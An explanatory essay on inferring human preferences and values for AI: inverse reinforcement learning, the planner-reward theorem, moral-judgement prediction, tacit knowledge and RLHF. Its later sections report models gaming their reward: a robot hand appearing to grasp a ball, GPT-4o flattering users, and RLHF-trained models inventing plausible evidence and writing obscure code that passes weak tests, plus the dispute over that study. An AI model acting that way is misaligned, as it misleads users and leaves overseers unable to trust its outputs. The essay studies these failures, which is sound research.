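David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to extend that system's approach far beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. People who rate a model's answers usually do so before anyone has acted on them, which Silver and Sutton call "human prejudgement". An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it, for example, is predicting how the cake will turn out. Silver and Sutton would accept a report of how the cake tasted as a reward, along with measurements such as heart rate or exam results, because it concerns what happened.

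Evidence from Go supports part of their argument. The network that learned from game results overtook the one that learned from experts. Rewarding the first network for moves experts approved of might have discouraged its new corner sequences. Silver told an audience in Heidelberg, Physics World reports, that giving AI the knowledge people already have doesn't show how it can learn for itself.

A game of Go has a single agreed result, so a program can learn what leads to a win by playing millions of games. By contrast, suppose someone asks an assistant to help them get fitter. One plan adds 2,000 steps a day but takes away half an hour of sleep, while another adds sleep and cuts the steps. A fitness tracker can measure both, but its measurements don't determine how many steps are worth an hour of sleep.

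Silver and Sutton propose that the system learn which measurements to use from the person's request and later feedback. A few comments could then guide a great deal of learning from the tracker, which could greatly reduce the number of human judgements needed. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* agrees with them about how powerful such systems could become, but strongly disputes their view that there is a known, straightforward way to make the systems follow human commands or care about human welfare. Feedback may also arrive late. If the user complains of tiredness after a month, the system can give sleep more weight, but by then it has spent a month optimising the wrong balance.

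## What behaviour and text reveal about preferences and morals

A fitness tracker can't measure how many steps its user thinks an hour of sleep is worth, but his choices may reveal it. If he gets up an hour early every day to go running, he presumably values the run more than the sleep. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) automates this kind of inference. It starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function.

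The behaviour takes the form of a *policy*, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. The algorithm also needs an assumption about how people get from what they want to what they do. It could assume that they always choose the best action. A more forgiving assumption, *Boltzmann rationality*, is that they choose better actions more often:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s. If running is worth 2 and staying in bed is worth 0, the man gets up with probability e²/(e² + 1), or on about 88% of mornings.

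### Which ambiguities matter

Even if someone always chooses the best action, their choices don't fully determine their reward function. Doubling every reward, or adding 3 to each, doesn't change which action is best in any situation. This ambiguity is harmless because an assistant that maximised the altered rewards would act the same way.

Some ambiguities matter, but observing the person in more environments can resolve them. Suppose a woman walks to work through a park. She may like the park, or it may simply be the shortest way. If the city opens a shorter street and she keeps walking through the park, she probably likes the park.

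A more general case is *potential shaping*, which replaces the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + E[ψ(s′)] − ψ(s)

where s′ is the next situation, E is the average over what might happen, and ψ is any function of the situation. If ψ is 3 in the park and 0 elsewhere, the woman gains 3 when she enters the park and loses 3 when she leaves. The two cancel out, so her best route stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites a 1999 proof that potential shaping never changes which policies are best. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under a standard model of noisy choice, behaviour in one fixed environment determines the reward function only up to such changes and the rewards for things that never happen.

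Suppose builders reroute the turn into the park so that it leads to a new street. The reward for taking that turn still includes the extra 3, but it is no longer subtracted later, so the best route can differ between the original and the altered reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes earlier work that reduced the ambiguity in this way, by combining information from several environments.

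Watching someone in more environments doesn't necessarily help if the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. Maya is trying to lose weight. She never buys cake at the shop, but she eats a slice whenever someone offers her one at a party. Suppose a slice gives her 2 units of pleasure and takes away 5 units of health. At the shop she counts the full loss, gets 2 − 5 = −3, and walks past. With the cake in front of her, she counts only a fifth of the loss, gets 2 − 1 = 1, and eats it.

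Most people would say Maya wants to lose weight and sometimes gives in to the temptation to eat cake. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality can attribute one slice to chance, but if she eats cake at all twenty parties she attends, it will infer that she wants to eat it.

### The planner-reward theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem has no solution without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. The argument is short:

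1. The person's policy π is the result of applying the planner to the reward function, so π = p(R).
2. Suppose an observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up. Watching for longer would then teach the observer nothing.
3. Take any reward function at all. There is a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π, and this planner combined with that reward function fits the behaviour perfectly.
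4. The behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

The table gives several explanations of what Maya does.

| Reward function | Planner | What Maya is like |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure 2, health −5 | Underweights health when cake is in front of her | She wants to lose weight but gives in to temptation |
| 1 for cake at parties, −3 for cake from shops | Always picks the best action | She likes cake at parties and makes no mistakes |
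| 0 for everything | Outputs her behaviour whatever the reward | She wants nothing |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest immediate reward | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest immediate reward | She hates what she does and always does the worst thing |
| Pleasure −2, health +5 | The planner in the first row, with its aim reversed | She dislikes cake, wants to gain weight, and wrongly leaves cake on the shelf |

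Armstrong and Mindermann call the third, fourth and fifth explanations degenerate. The fifth reverses the sign of both the planner and the reward function in the first row. Given any reward function, the reversed planner −p does what p would do given the opposite one, so the two changes cancel out and −p(−R) = p(R).

These explanations predict the same behaviour, but an assistant would act very differently depending on which one it accepted. It might hide the cake, serve it at every party, or try to make Maya gain weight. The paper also applies an earlier result on unreliable rewards to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

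### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. No pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than π, because a program for the pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce π. The degenerate pairs are barely more complex than π, because a program for π needs only a few extra symbols to produce one of them. If the shortest program for Maya's behaviour takes 1,000 bits and "ignore the reward" takes 10, the pair in which she wants nothing takes about 1,010.

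The sensible pair must also specify her biases, and real biases are complicated. In one well-known experiment, people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would contain many such details, while the degenerate pairs need none. The sign-flipped pair includes them too and is about as complex as the sensible pair, so simplicity can't reliably tell the two apart.

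The weakest step is the paper's conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. If Maya's wishes and weaknesses do produce her behaviour, the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour might compute it from them. The 1,000 bits would then already include the sensible pair, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. Nobody has shown this, and a brain may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. Even if it does, the sign-flipped pair is only slightly more complex than the sensible one.

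Complexity also depends on the language the programs are written in. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a language could represent the sensible pair by the single symbol "0" and make every other pair extremely long. They therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number have short programs. Someone could choose a language with a short word for "temptation", but this would build in the assumption the observer lacked. Similarly, in the example of the three emails, the choice of basic words decided whether "invoice" looked like a natural category.

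The paper links its theorem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is, unless some further assumption connects them. In this case behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum covers all planners. Without P(p), a view of which planners are likely, this probability is undefined. The parallel with Hume isn't exact, because what Maya wants is arguably a fact about her. But when she wants both the cake and the weight loss, the question of which wish an assistant should serve is partly about what ought to happen.

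### Assumptions that people share

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest building a few of them into the algorithm.

Assuming a specific human bias is risky when inferring preferences from behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An algorithm that assumes people overvalue the present, rather than underestimate how long tasks take, may infer that the student enjoys writing all night. A helpful assistant might then delete the draft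 so that the student could write it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments, and also that either the person is close to rational or the algorithm is given what the person wants in some of the tasks. Either of these last two assumptions rules out the sign-flipped explanation. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases planned their moves around a grid. Learning how people plan could give better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned much less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting losses far outweighed this benefit.

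A known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a world in which two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the choice doesn't show which reward the person prefers. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can learn more from this person than from the rational one.

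No model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, so it matters how much harm small errors do. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

Another approach examines how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet either because she wants the money or because she wants her opponent to win and be flattered. A program for the first motive estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high. A program for the second estimates it from the opponent's confidence and calls if it is low. Both programs may call on the same hand, but someone who could read the program could tell her motive, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. The brain has no labelled variables, so the problem becomes how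 to interpret what happens inside it.

### What people write about their mistakes

People also describe their mistakes in words. Maya may write in her diary that she ate cake again and regrets it, and psychology textbooks explain why people give in to temptation. The theorem covers this evidence too, because writing is behaviour. A planner that ignores all rewards could produce the diary along with everything else Maya does. People's words also don't always describe what they want, as a dishonest politician's speeches show.

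Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, asks how much help an algorithm would need before it could learn from texts such as psychology papers and novels. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases give the algorithm a rough idea of what a bias is, and it can learn the rest from the texts. In his pessimistic scenario, the three categories are too entangled for a few examples to be enough. He argues that the bias of letting an irrelevant number influence a price is formally very similar to a taste, but quite different from racial bias and hindsight bias, which also differ from each other. The algorithm would then sort the labelled examples correctly but misclassify other cases, however intelligent it was.

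Language models have made the optimistic scenario look more likely for ordinary cases. They have learned how people use words such as "regret" and "temptation", and a current model given Maya's story would very probably interpret it as most readers do. Nobody had to label examples for this, but the assumptions still came from people, who had already distinguished biases from preferences in millions of texts. Models are less likely to find a clear answer where people disagree about whether something is a bias or a preference.

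In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Maya eats the cake, but she might approve if an assistant put it away. Her preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference may come from a bias that affects her actions more than her approval. Comparing the two should reduce the number of assumptions an algorithm needs, though it would still need some. Maya might approve of the diet only because it sounds virtuous, which would make her behaviour the better guide.

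### Preferences in an arranged room

People's past behaviour also leaves traces in their surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that a robot entering a home finds it already arranged to suit the people who live there. In their main example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The vase is still intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, which suggests that she cares about it.

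Their method looks for the reward parameters θ that make the observed state s₀ most probable:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

where the sum covers every history τ that could have ended in s₀, and Alice is assumed to be Boltzmann-rational. Suppose that someone who didn't care about vases would break this one on half of all trips across the room, and someone who cared never would. After one trip, an intact vase doubles the odds that Alice cares. After ten, it multiplies them by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

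Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds.

| What the robot found | What it inferred | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| An intact vase near Alice's route | Broken vases are bad | Walked around the vase |
| Apples in a basket near apple trees | Apples belong in the basket | Picked apples, although nobody had asked it to |
| A toy train running, and one of two batteries gone | The train should keep running | Put in the other battery |
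| An intact vase far from Alice's route | Almost nothing about vases | Broke the vase |

Simpler methods that penalise all changes, or all irreversible ones, protected both vases but picked no apples. They also failed to deliver the battery when the robot's explicit task didn't reward keeping the train running. The new method could not distinguish a wish for the train to run from a dislike of batteries, because both fit a missing battery and a running train about equally well, so it inferred some of each.

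The robot broke the distant vase because it knew where Alice had started, and no sensible route from there went near the vase. When the researchers removed this knowledge, the robot had to consider routes on which she could have broken the vase, and it left the vase intact. The method also needs a reasonable estimate of how long Alice has been active. Two apples in a basket suggest an interest in apples if she has had only a few minutes, but not if she has had all day.

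The researchers gave these robots an exact model of their world and chose which features could matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of this information with learned models, and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot of a simulated body performing it.

An inbox is an arranged environment too. If the owner has deleted every newsletter for years and kept every message from an accountant, a program can infer a good deal without asking for labels. But the method relies on an assumption about rationality, so the planner-reward theorem still applies. Four thousand unread emails could mean that the owner doesn't care about them or has fallen behind. Some preferences also leave no such trace. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which people want but did nothing to put there.

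### Predicting what people call wrong

Moral judgements are easier to collect than private preferences, because people discuss them so much. Alizadeh and colleagues describe an earlier system, Delphi, that learned moral judgements directly from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgements by crowd workers on everyday situations. Delphi predicted such judgements more accurately than standard language models did.

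Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether base models already contain these judgements. They used ICM, which searches for labels that a base model can predict from one another, on four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A typical item is "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", which the model must label true or false.

On 2,024 items from the Norm Bank, ICM was at least 81% accurate with every model. When asked directly, the smaller Llama base model did little better than chance, and the larger one reached about 75%. ICM also beat the chat versions of all four models, even when those versions saw many labelled examples. For three of the models, training on ICM's labels worked slightly better than training on human labels. This comparison may not be exact, because the paper describes the models trained on human labels as chat models, while ICM started from base models.

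The second test was ETHICS, a benchmark with separate sections for different kinds of moral reasoning. The table compares the base models' direct answers with ICM's labels.

| Section | Model | Direct answers | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Everyday morality | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Duties and justice | Llama 3.1 8B | about 58% | about 80% |
| Utilitarian comparisons | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
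| Utilitarian comparisons | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low utilitarian scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The questions may also be less clear. One is whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek is more pleasant if a little brother giggles throughout or if he gets tired enough to nap without whining, and the answer depends on how much someone enjoys quiet.

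The high scores partly reflect how researchers built the benchmark. Annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain judged the ETHICS scenarios, and the researchers discarded any that fell short of an agreement threshold, such as four out of five. A scenario on which 95% of people agree would pass that threshold 98% of the time, while one that splits people 60 to 40 would pass 42% of the time. About a fifth of the 60-40 scenarios that pass would be labelled with the minority's verdict. The longer scenarios came from a public Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, so the models' pretraining data may include some of the verdicts. The tests also overlap, since the Norm Bank includes the everyday section of ETHICS.

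A third test combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 groups of people to make sentences such as "women have the right to equal pay". Base models failed to affirm the right in 12.0% of cases, chat models in 9.9%, and ICM in 4.1%. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in social bias, but ICM may also have done well because the expected answer seems to be "True" throughout and ICM tends to give every item the same label when no consistency rule prevents it. A "False" answer may also be accurate, because many groups don't have these rights in practice. All the models made far fewer errors when the statements used "should have" instead of "have".

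Overall, the results are good evidence that base models can predict widely shared moral judgements without new labels.

### Moral opinions and moral questions

Predicting what people call wrong does not establish what is wrong. The Norm Bank is meant to record its participants' views, not to set a standard to follow. A model trained only on the writings of a slave-owning society could predict very accurately that its members considered slavery acceptable, but that accuracy would be no evidence that they were right.

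A model might do more than repeat the majority view. People often change their moral opinions when someone points out a conflict between them, and a model could look for such conflicts on a large scale. The philosopher John Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which general principles and particular judgements have been adjusted until they fit together. Armstrong and Mindermann object that such proposals have all been underdefined and disputed. The outcome may also depend on which judgements someone starts with and which ones they revise when judgements conflict.

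When groups disagree, even the prediction task has no single right answer. Suppose that 70% of one group and 30% of another think it is wrong to put an ageing parent in a care home. If four-fifths of the annotators come from the first group and the rest from the second, 62% of them will call it wrong. If the proportions are reversed, 38% will. The majority label therefore depends on which group supplies most of the annotators, even when nobody's opinion changes.

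A model can represent both opinions. Given a person's group, it can predict their answer correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% without that information if the groups are equally large. But the question "Is this wrong?" doesn't specify a group. A method like ICM would probably return whichever view is more salient in the training data, so whose opinion it returns depends partly on the choice of corpus. Alizadeh and colleagues cite disagreement and cultural variety as reasons to avoid human labels, yet they too score every answer against a single label.

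People also disagree about the assumptions needed to infer preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. They also cite experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on choices between gambles, in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An assistant that asked those who changed their minds would have recorded different preferences before and after the argument.

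## Tacit knowledge and learning from human comparisons

What people do and write can't record everything they know, because some of it is hard to put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge *tacit* and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His main example was recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend from a thousand strangers but can't explain how.

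He also described how the police had begun to get around this difficulty by showing witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. A witness who couldn't describe a face could still choose the pictures that matched it, and together these made a reasonable likeness. Developers now use people's choices in a similar way to train machine learning systems.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

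The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge happens to be unspoken, but someone could write it down. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals learn it by taking part in that community.

Collins began by writing a master's thesis about a research group trying to copy a new type of laser (*Physics Today*, *Q&A*, 2021). In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) use the TEA laser as an example of relational knowledge. Scientists who worked from a circuit diagram would naturally put the laser's heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group hung the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the connecting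 lead short and its inductance low, but a scientist could copy the frame without knowing that. The difference became widely understood and described in terms of inductance only later.

A language model can learn this sort of knowledge once somebody has written it down. Before then, a photograph of a working laser would show where the capacitor was, but not that its position mattered more than the colour of the bench. Collins and Thorne add that research keeps producing new knowledge of this kind, so the written record is always behind.

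Polanyi worked out that a cyclist stays upright by steering into the fall, along a curve that gets gentler with the square of the speed. Knowing this rule doesn't help a beginner, who can't do the calculation in time. Collins points out that this is a limit of human bodies and brains, and that a fast enough machine could follow the rule. Text contains little of this bodily knowledge, but a machine may not need a rider's account of it, because sensors or a physics simulator can detect when the machine has fallen over.

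Riding in traffic is different, because it depends on what drivers and cyclists in a particular place expect of each other. Collins and Thorne give an example of collective knowledge from physics. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one respondent said the author clearly knew how to write a scientific paper. The physicists still chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the journal and the paper kept citing the same few people, and the paper looked like a typical attack on relativity, which they considered a dead issue.

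Some of these clues are recorded in published data. A program could count how often a journal cites itself, for example, though someone would have to decide how much is too much. Collins and Thorne accept that a language model might reach similar verdicts from the statistics of published text. They object that such statistics would also rule out every radical new idea, whereas physicists sometimes consider a wild claim because they respect the person who made it.

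### Can a model join a community?

*Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) attributes language models' weaknesses to the difference between learning from the internet and growing up in a society. Children learn a language and a moral code at home, more specialised skills at school, and a profession later. A language model gets its text without this order, and its developers try to correct its behaviour afterwards.

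Collins also believes that "language contains practice". Someone who spends long enough talking with a group of specialists can pass as one of them in a test, even without doing their work. If so, a model might acquire much of a community's knowledge from its conversations alone. Collins and Thorne concede that models may soon learn from speech, but they doubt that recordings would be enough. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and says he still lacked the general physics training they had all received before specialising. Collins and Thorne also worry that nobody would control whose speech went into the data, whereas scientists restrict who takes part in their discussions.

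The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* introduces Seth Baum's review of an earlier book in which Collins doubted that deep learning would soon produce human-like intelligence. Baum's review is mixed overall, but he calls the book's attention to language and society a worthy contribution, partly because social scientists have had too little say in the study of AI.

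Collins and Thorne claim that models seem to get cleverer because people have written more or have corrected the models by hand, not because the models reason better. That may well explain why a model can now solve a famous puzzle whose solution has spread online. It doesn't explain how AlphaGo Zero found corner sequences that no Go player had written about, or how language models improve when a program checks their answers. Collins and Thorne acknowledge such exceptions in games and in fields of science with fixed rules. Their argument is more convincing for judgements that no program can check, such as whether a paper deserves a physicist's time.

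### How comparisons become a reward

A physicist who can't list her criteria can still say which of two papers she would rather read. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons like this to train systems to behave in ways that people can recognise but not demonstrate. Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, needs someone to demonstrate the behaviour, which is difficult if the robot has many joints and is not shaped like a person.

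Their method repeats four steps:

1. The system tries the task, and the program takes pairs of clips from its attempts, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches each pair and chooses the better clip. The person can also call them equal or say that they can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score r.
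4. Reinforcement learning trains the system to get high scores from the reward model, which produces new attempts to compare.

The reward model predicts choices with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the total scores of the two clips. If A scores 1 more than B, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings use the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

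Training adjusts the scores to reduce −log P for the choice the person made. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so unexpected choices change the reward model more. Nobody has to explain what makes a clip good or rate it out of ten, because the model infers the score, a latent variable, from people's choices.

Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so Christiano and colleagues fixed the overall level by setting the average reward to zero.

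They also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. The 73% prediction then becomes 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or about 71%, and no prediction can go above 95%. Without this allowance, one mistaken answer on an obvious pair could distort the scores badly.

To save people's time, the researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the choices and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Disagreement was only a rough guide to which comparisons were useful, and on some tasks choosing pairs this way made the results worse. Collecting comparisons throughout training mattered more, because the system could otherwise learn to exploit mistakes in an early reward model.

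### From backflips to assistants

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. It was unclear how anyone could write a reward function for this movement. The training used about 900 human comparisons and took less than an hour of a person's time. Contractors in the paper's other experiments took three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, 900 comparisons would take 45–75 minutes.

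These answers contained very little information. Each comparison had three possible answers (left, right or equal), so 900 comparisons carried at most 900 × log₂ 3, or about 1,430 bits, which is less than 180 bytes. The robot learned how to move its joints by practising in the simulator, and the comparisons only had to provide a standard for judging its attempts.

OpenAI applied the method to a general language model in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The contractors first wrote good responses, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations. The contractors then ranked alternative responses to prompts from a set of 33,000. A ranking of four responses provides six comparisons. Finally, OpenAI trained the model on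 31,000 prompts without human labels, using a reward model to score its responses. This sequence became known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer had to come from a given text, the InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The InstructGPT models still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a question's false premise.

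Comparisons have remained a normal part of training. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, list ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude among the models that developers have trained with RLHF or its variants. One variant, direct preference optimisation, does without a separate reward model. It treats

r = β log(p/p₀)

as the score of a response, where p is its probability under the model being trained, p₀ is its probability under the model before this training, and β is a constant. Putting this into the formula for choices gives a way to train the language model on the comparisons directly.

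Wen and colleagues, who developed ICM, wrote in 2025 that developers still relied on human demonstrations or preferences to specify what they wanted. But human comparisons now supply only part of the training signal. Automatic checkers provide many of the rewards for maths and code, and models often replace human raters.

Some comparisons come from users instead of paid raters. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two models and vote for the better one. Products also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users excessively. The company later said that a new reward based on these ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

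### What raters can't see, know or agree on

A comparison can only contain information that affects the rater's choice. Lang and Forré mention an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The raters watched a video, and sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it. The raters approved these attempts, so the system got a reward for appearing to grasp the ball.

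Sometimes raters can see the whole of a response but don't know enough to judge it. Suppose two responses give different advice on whether it is safe to take two medicines together. A rater without medical training may choose the one that sounds more confident. Thousands of such choices would give a good estimate of what sounds right to people like this rater, but collecting more of them would not make that estimate a better guide to what is safe.

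Raters may also want different things. Suppose 60% of them always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. The reward model learns a reward that is higher for short answers by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would learn the same difference if every rater preferred short answers 60% of the time. A system that only maximises this reward will give short answers to everyone, including, in the first case, the 40% who always prefer long ones.

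Ouyang and colleagues write that their method fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general. Contractors who had provided no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This suggests that the model had not just learned the quirks of the contractors who trained it, but it is weak evidence about what people unlike OpenAI's contractors would prefer.

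### Convincing but wrong answers

If raters reward answers that look right, training could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and in the other, it wrote a program. The researchers showed people outputs from before and after reinforcement learning and asked them to judge whether each output was correct. People had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

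For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because people checking a program wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | People's error rate | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
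|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, people ended up with an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than guessing at random.

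The question-answering models had learned to invent more plausible evidence, including statistics, and to stop contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. The programs had become harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. In one example, a program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easy to spot.

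People used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so their additional mistakes did not come from reduced effort. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in this experiment's code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the training program cut them off after about 480. For 86–88% of the questions, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer. The reward model was given none of the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model had no way to reward it for doing so. When they re-ran the original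 setup, the trained model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, either A or B.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they used the new model but kept the stories cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement seems to have come from restoring the text.

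This replication covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. The programming task had similar but milder problems. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a strict limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

The original researchers defend their choices in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that they hid the story from the reward model on purpose, because real raters have no time to check a long document, and that many developers cut long texts to save computation. Critics reply that the original paper presented the setup as ordinary training and didn't mention these choices.

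The false acceptance rates still show that people can be much worse at judging a model after this kind of training. But the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It better fits the narrower claim that if the reward can't depend on whether an answer is correct, training will favour answers that merely seem correct. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that training on users' feedback has already led models in real products to do so.

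### Modelling what the rater believes

Giving raters more time and information would help, but some systems may eventually do things that no rater can fully follow. Lang and Forré propose interpreting feedback according to what the rater believes the system did. If a rater approves of the robot hand because she mistakenly believes it is holding the ball, her approval is still good evidence that she wants it to hold the ball, so the reward should go to that behaviour.

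They describe behaviour by a set of features, such as "the program works" and "the program has a security hole". Each feature i has a value Rᵢ to the rater. The true value of a behaviour is Σ λᵢRᵢ, where λᵢ measures how far feature i is present. The rater's score is Σ εᵢRᵢ, where εᵢ measures how far she believes it is present.

Suppose a rater scores two programs that both work and both have a security hole, but she notices the hole only in the second.

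| Program | What she believes | What is true | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Works | Works, has a hole | 1 |
| Second | Works, has a hole | Works, has a hole | −4 |

If a method doesn't account for her beliefs, the two cases are identical except for their scores, and its best estimate for both is the average, −1.5. Accounting for her beliefs lets it infer that a working program is worth 1 to her and a security hole −5, and then correct the first program's score to 1 − 5 = −4.

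This depends on the second program. If the rater never noticed a security hole, her scores would be consistent with security holes having any value, even a positive one. Lang and Forré call a model of the rater's beliefs *complete* if her feedback determines the true value of every behaviour. It is enough that the combinations of features she believes are present vary enough to reconstruct, by adding and subtracting, every combination that can really occur. She can make many mistakes, but she must sometimes notice each kind of problem.

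The method also requires knowing what the rater believed, which her scores alone don't reveal, just as a person's behaviour alone doesn't reveal how rational they are. Lang and Forré show that the method doesn't need an exact account of her beliefs if it has a complete model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows.

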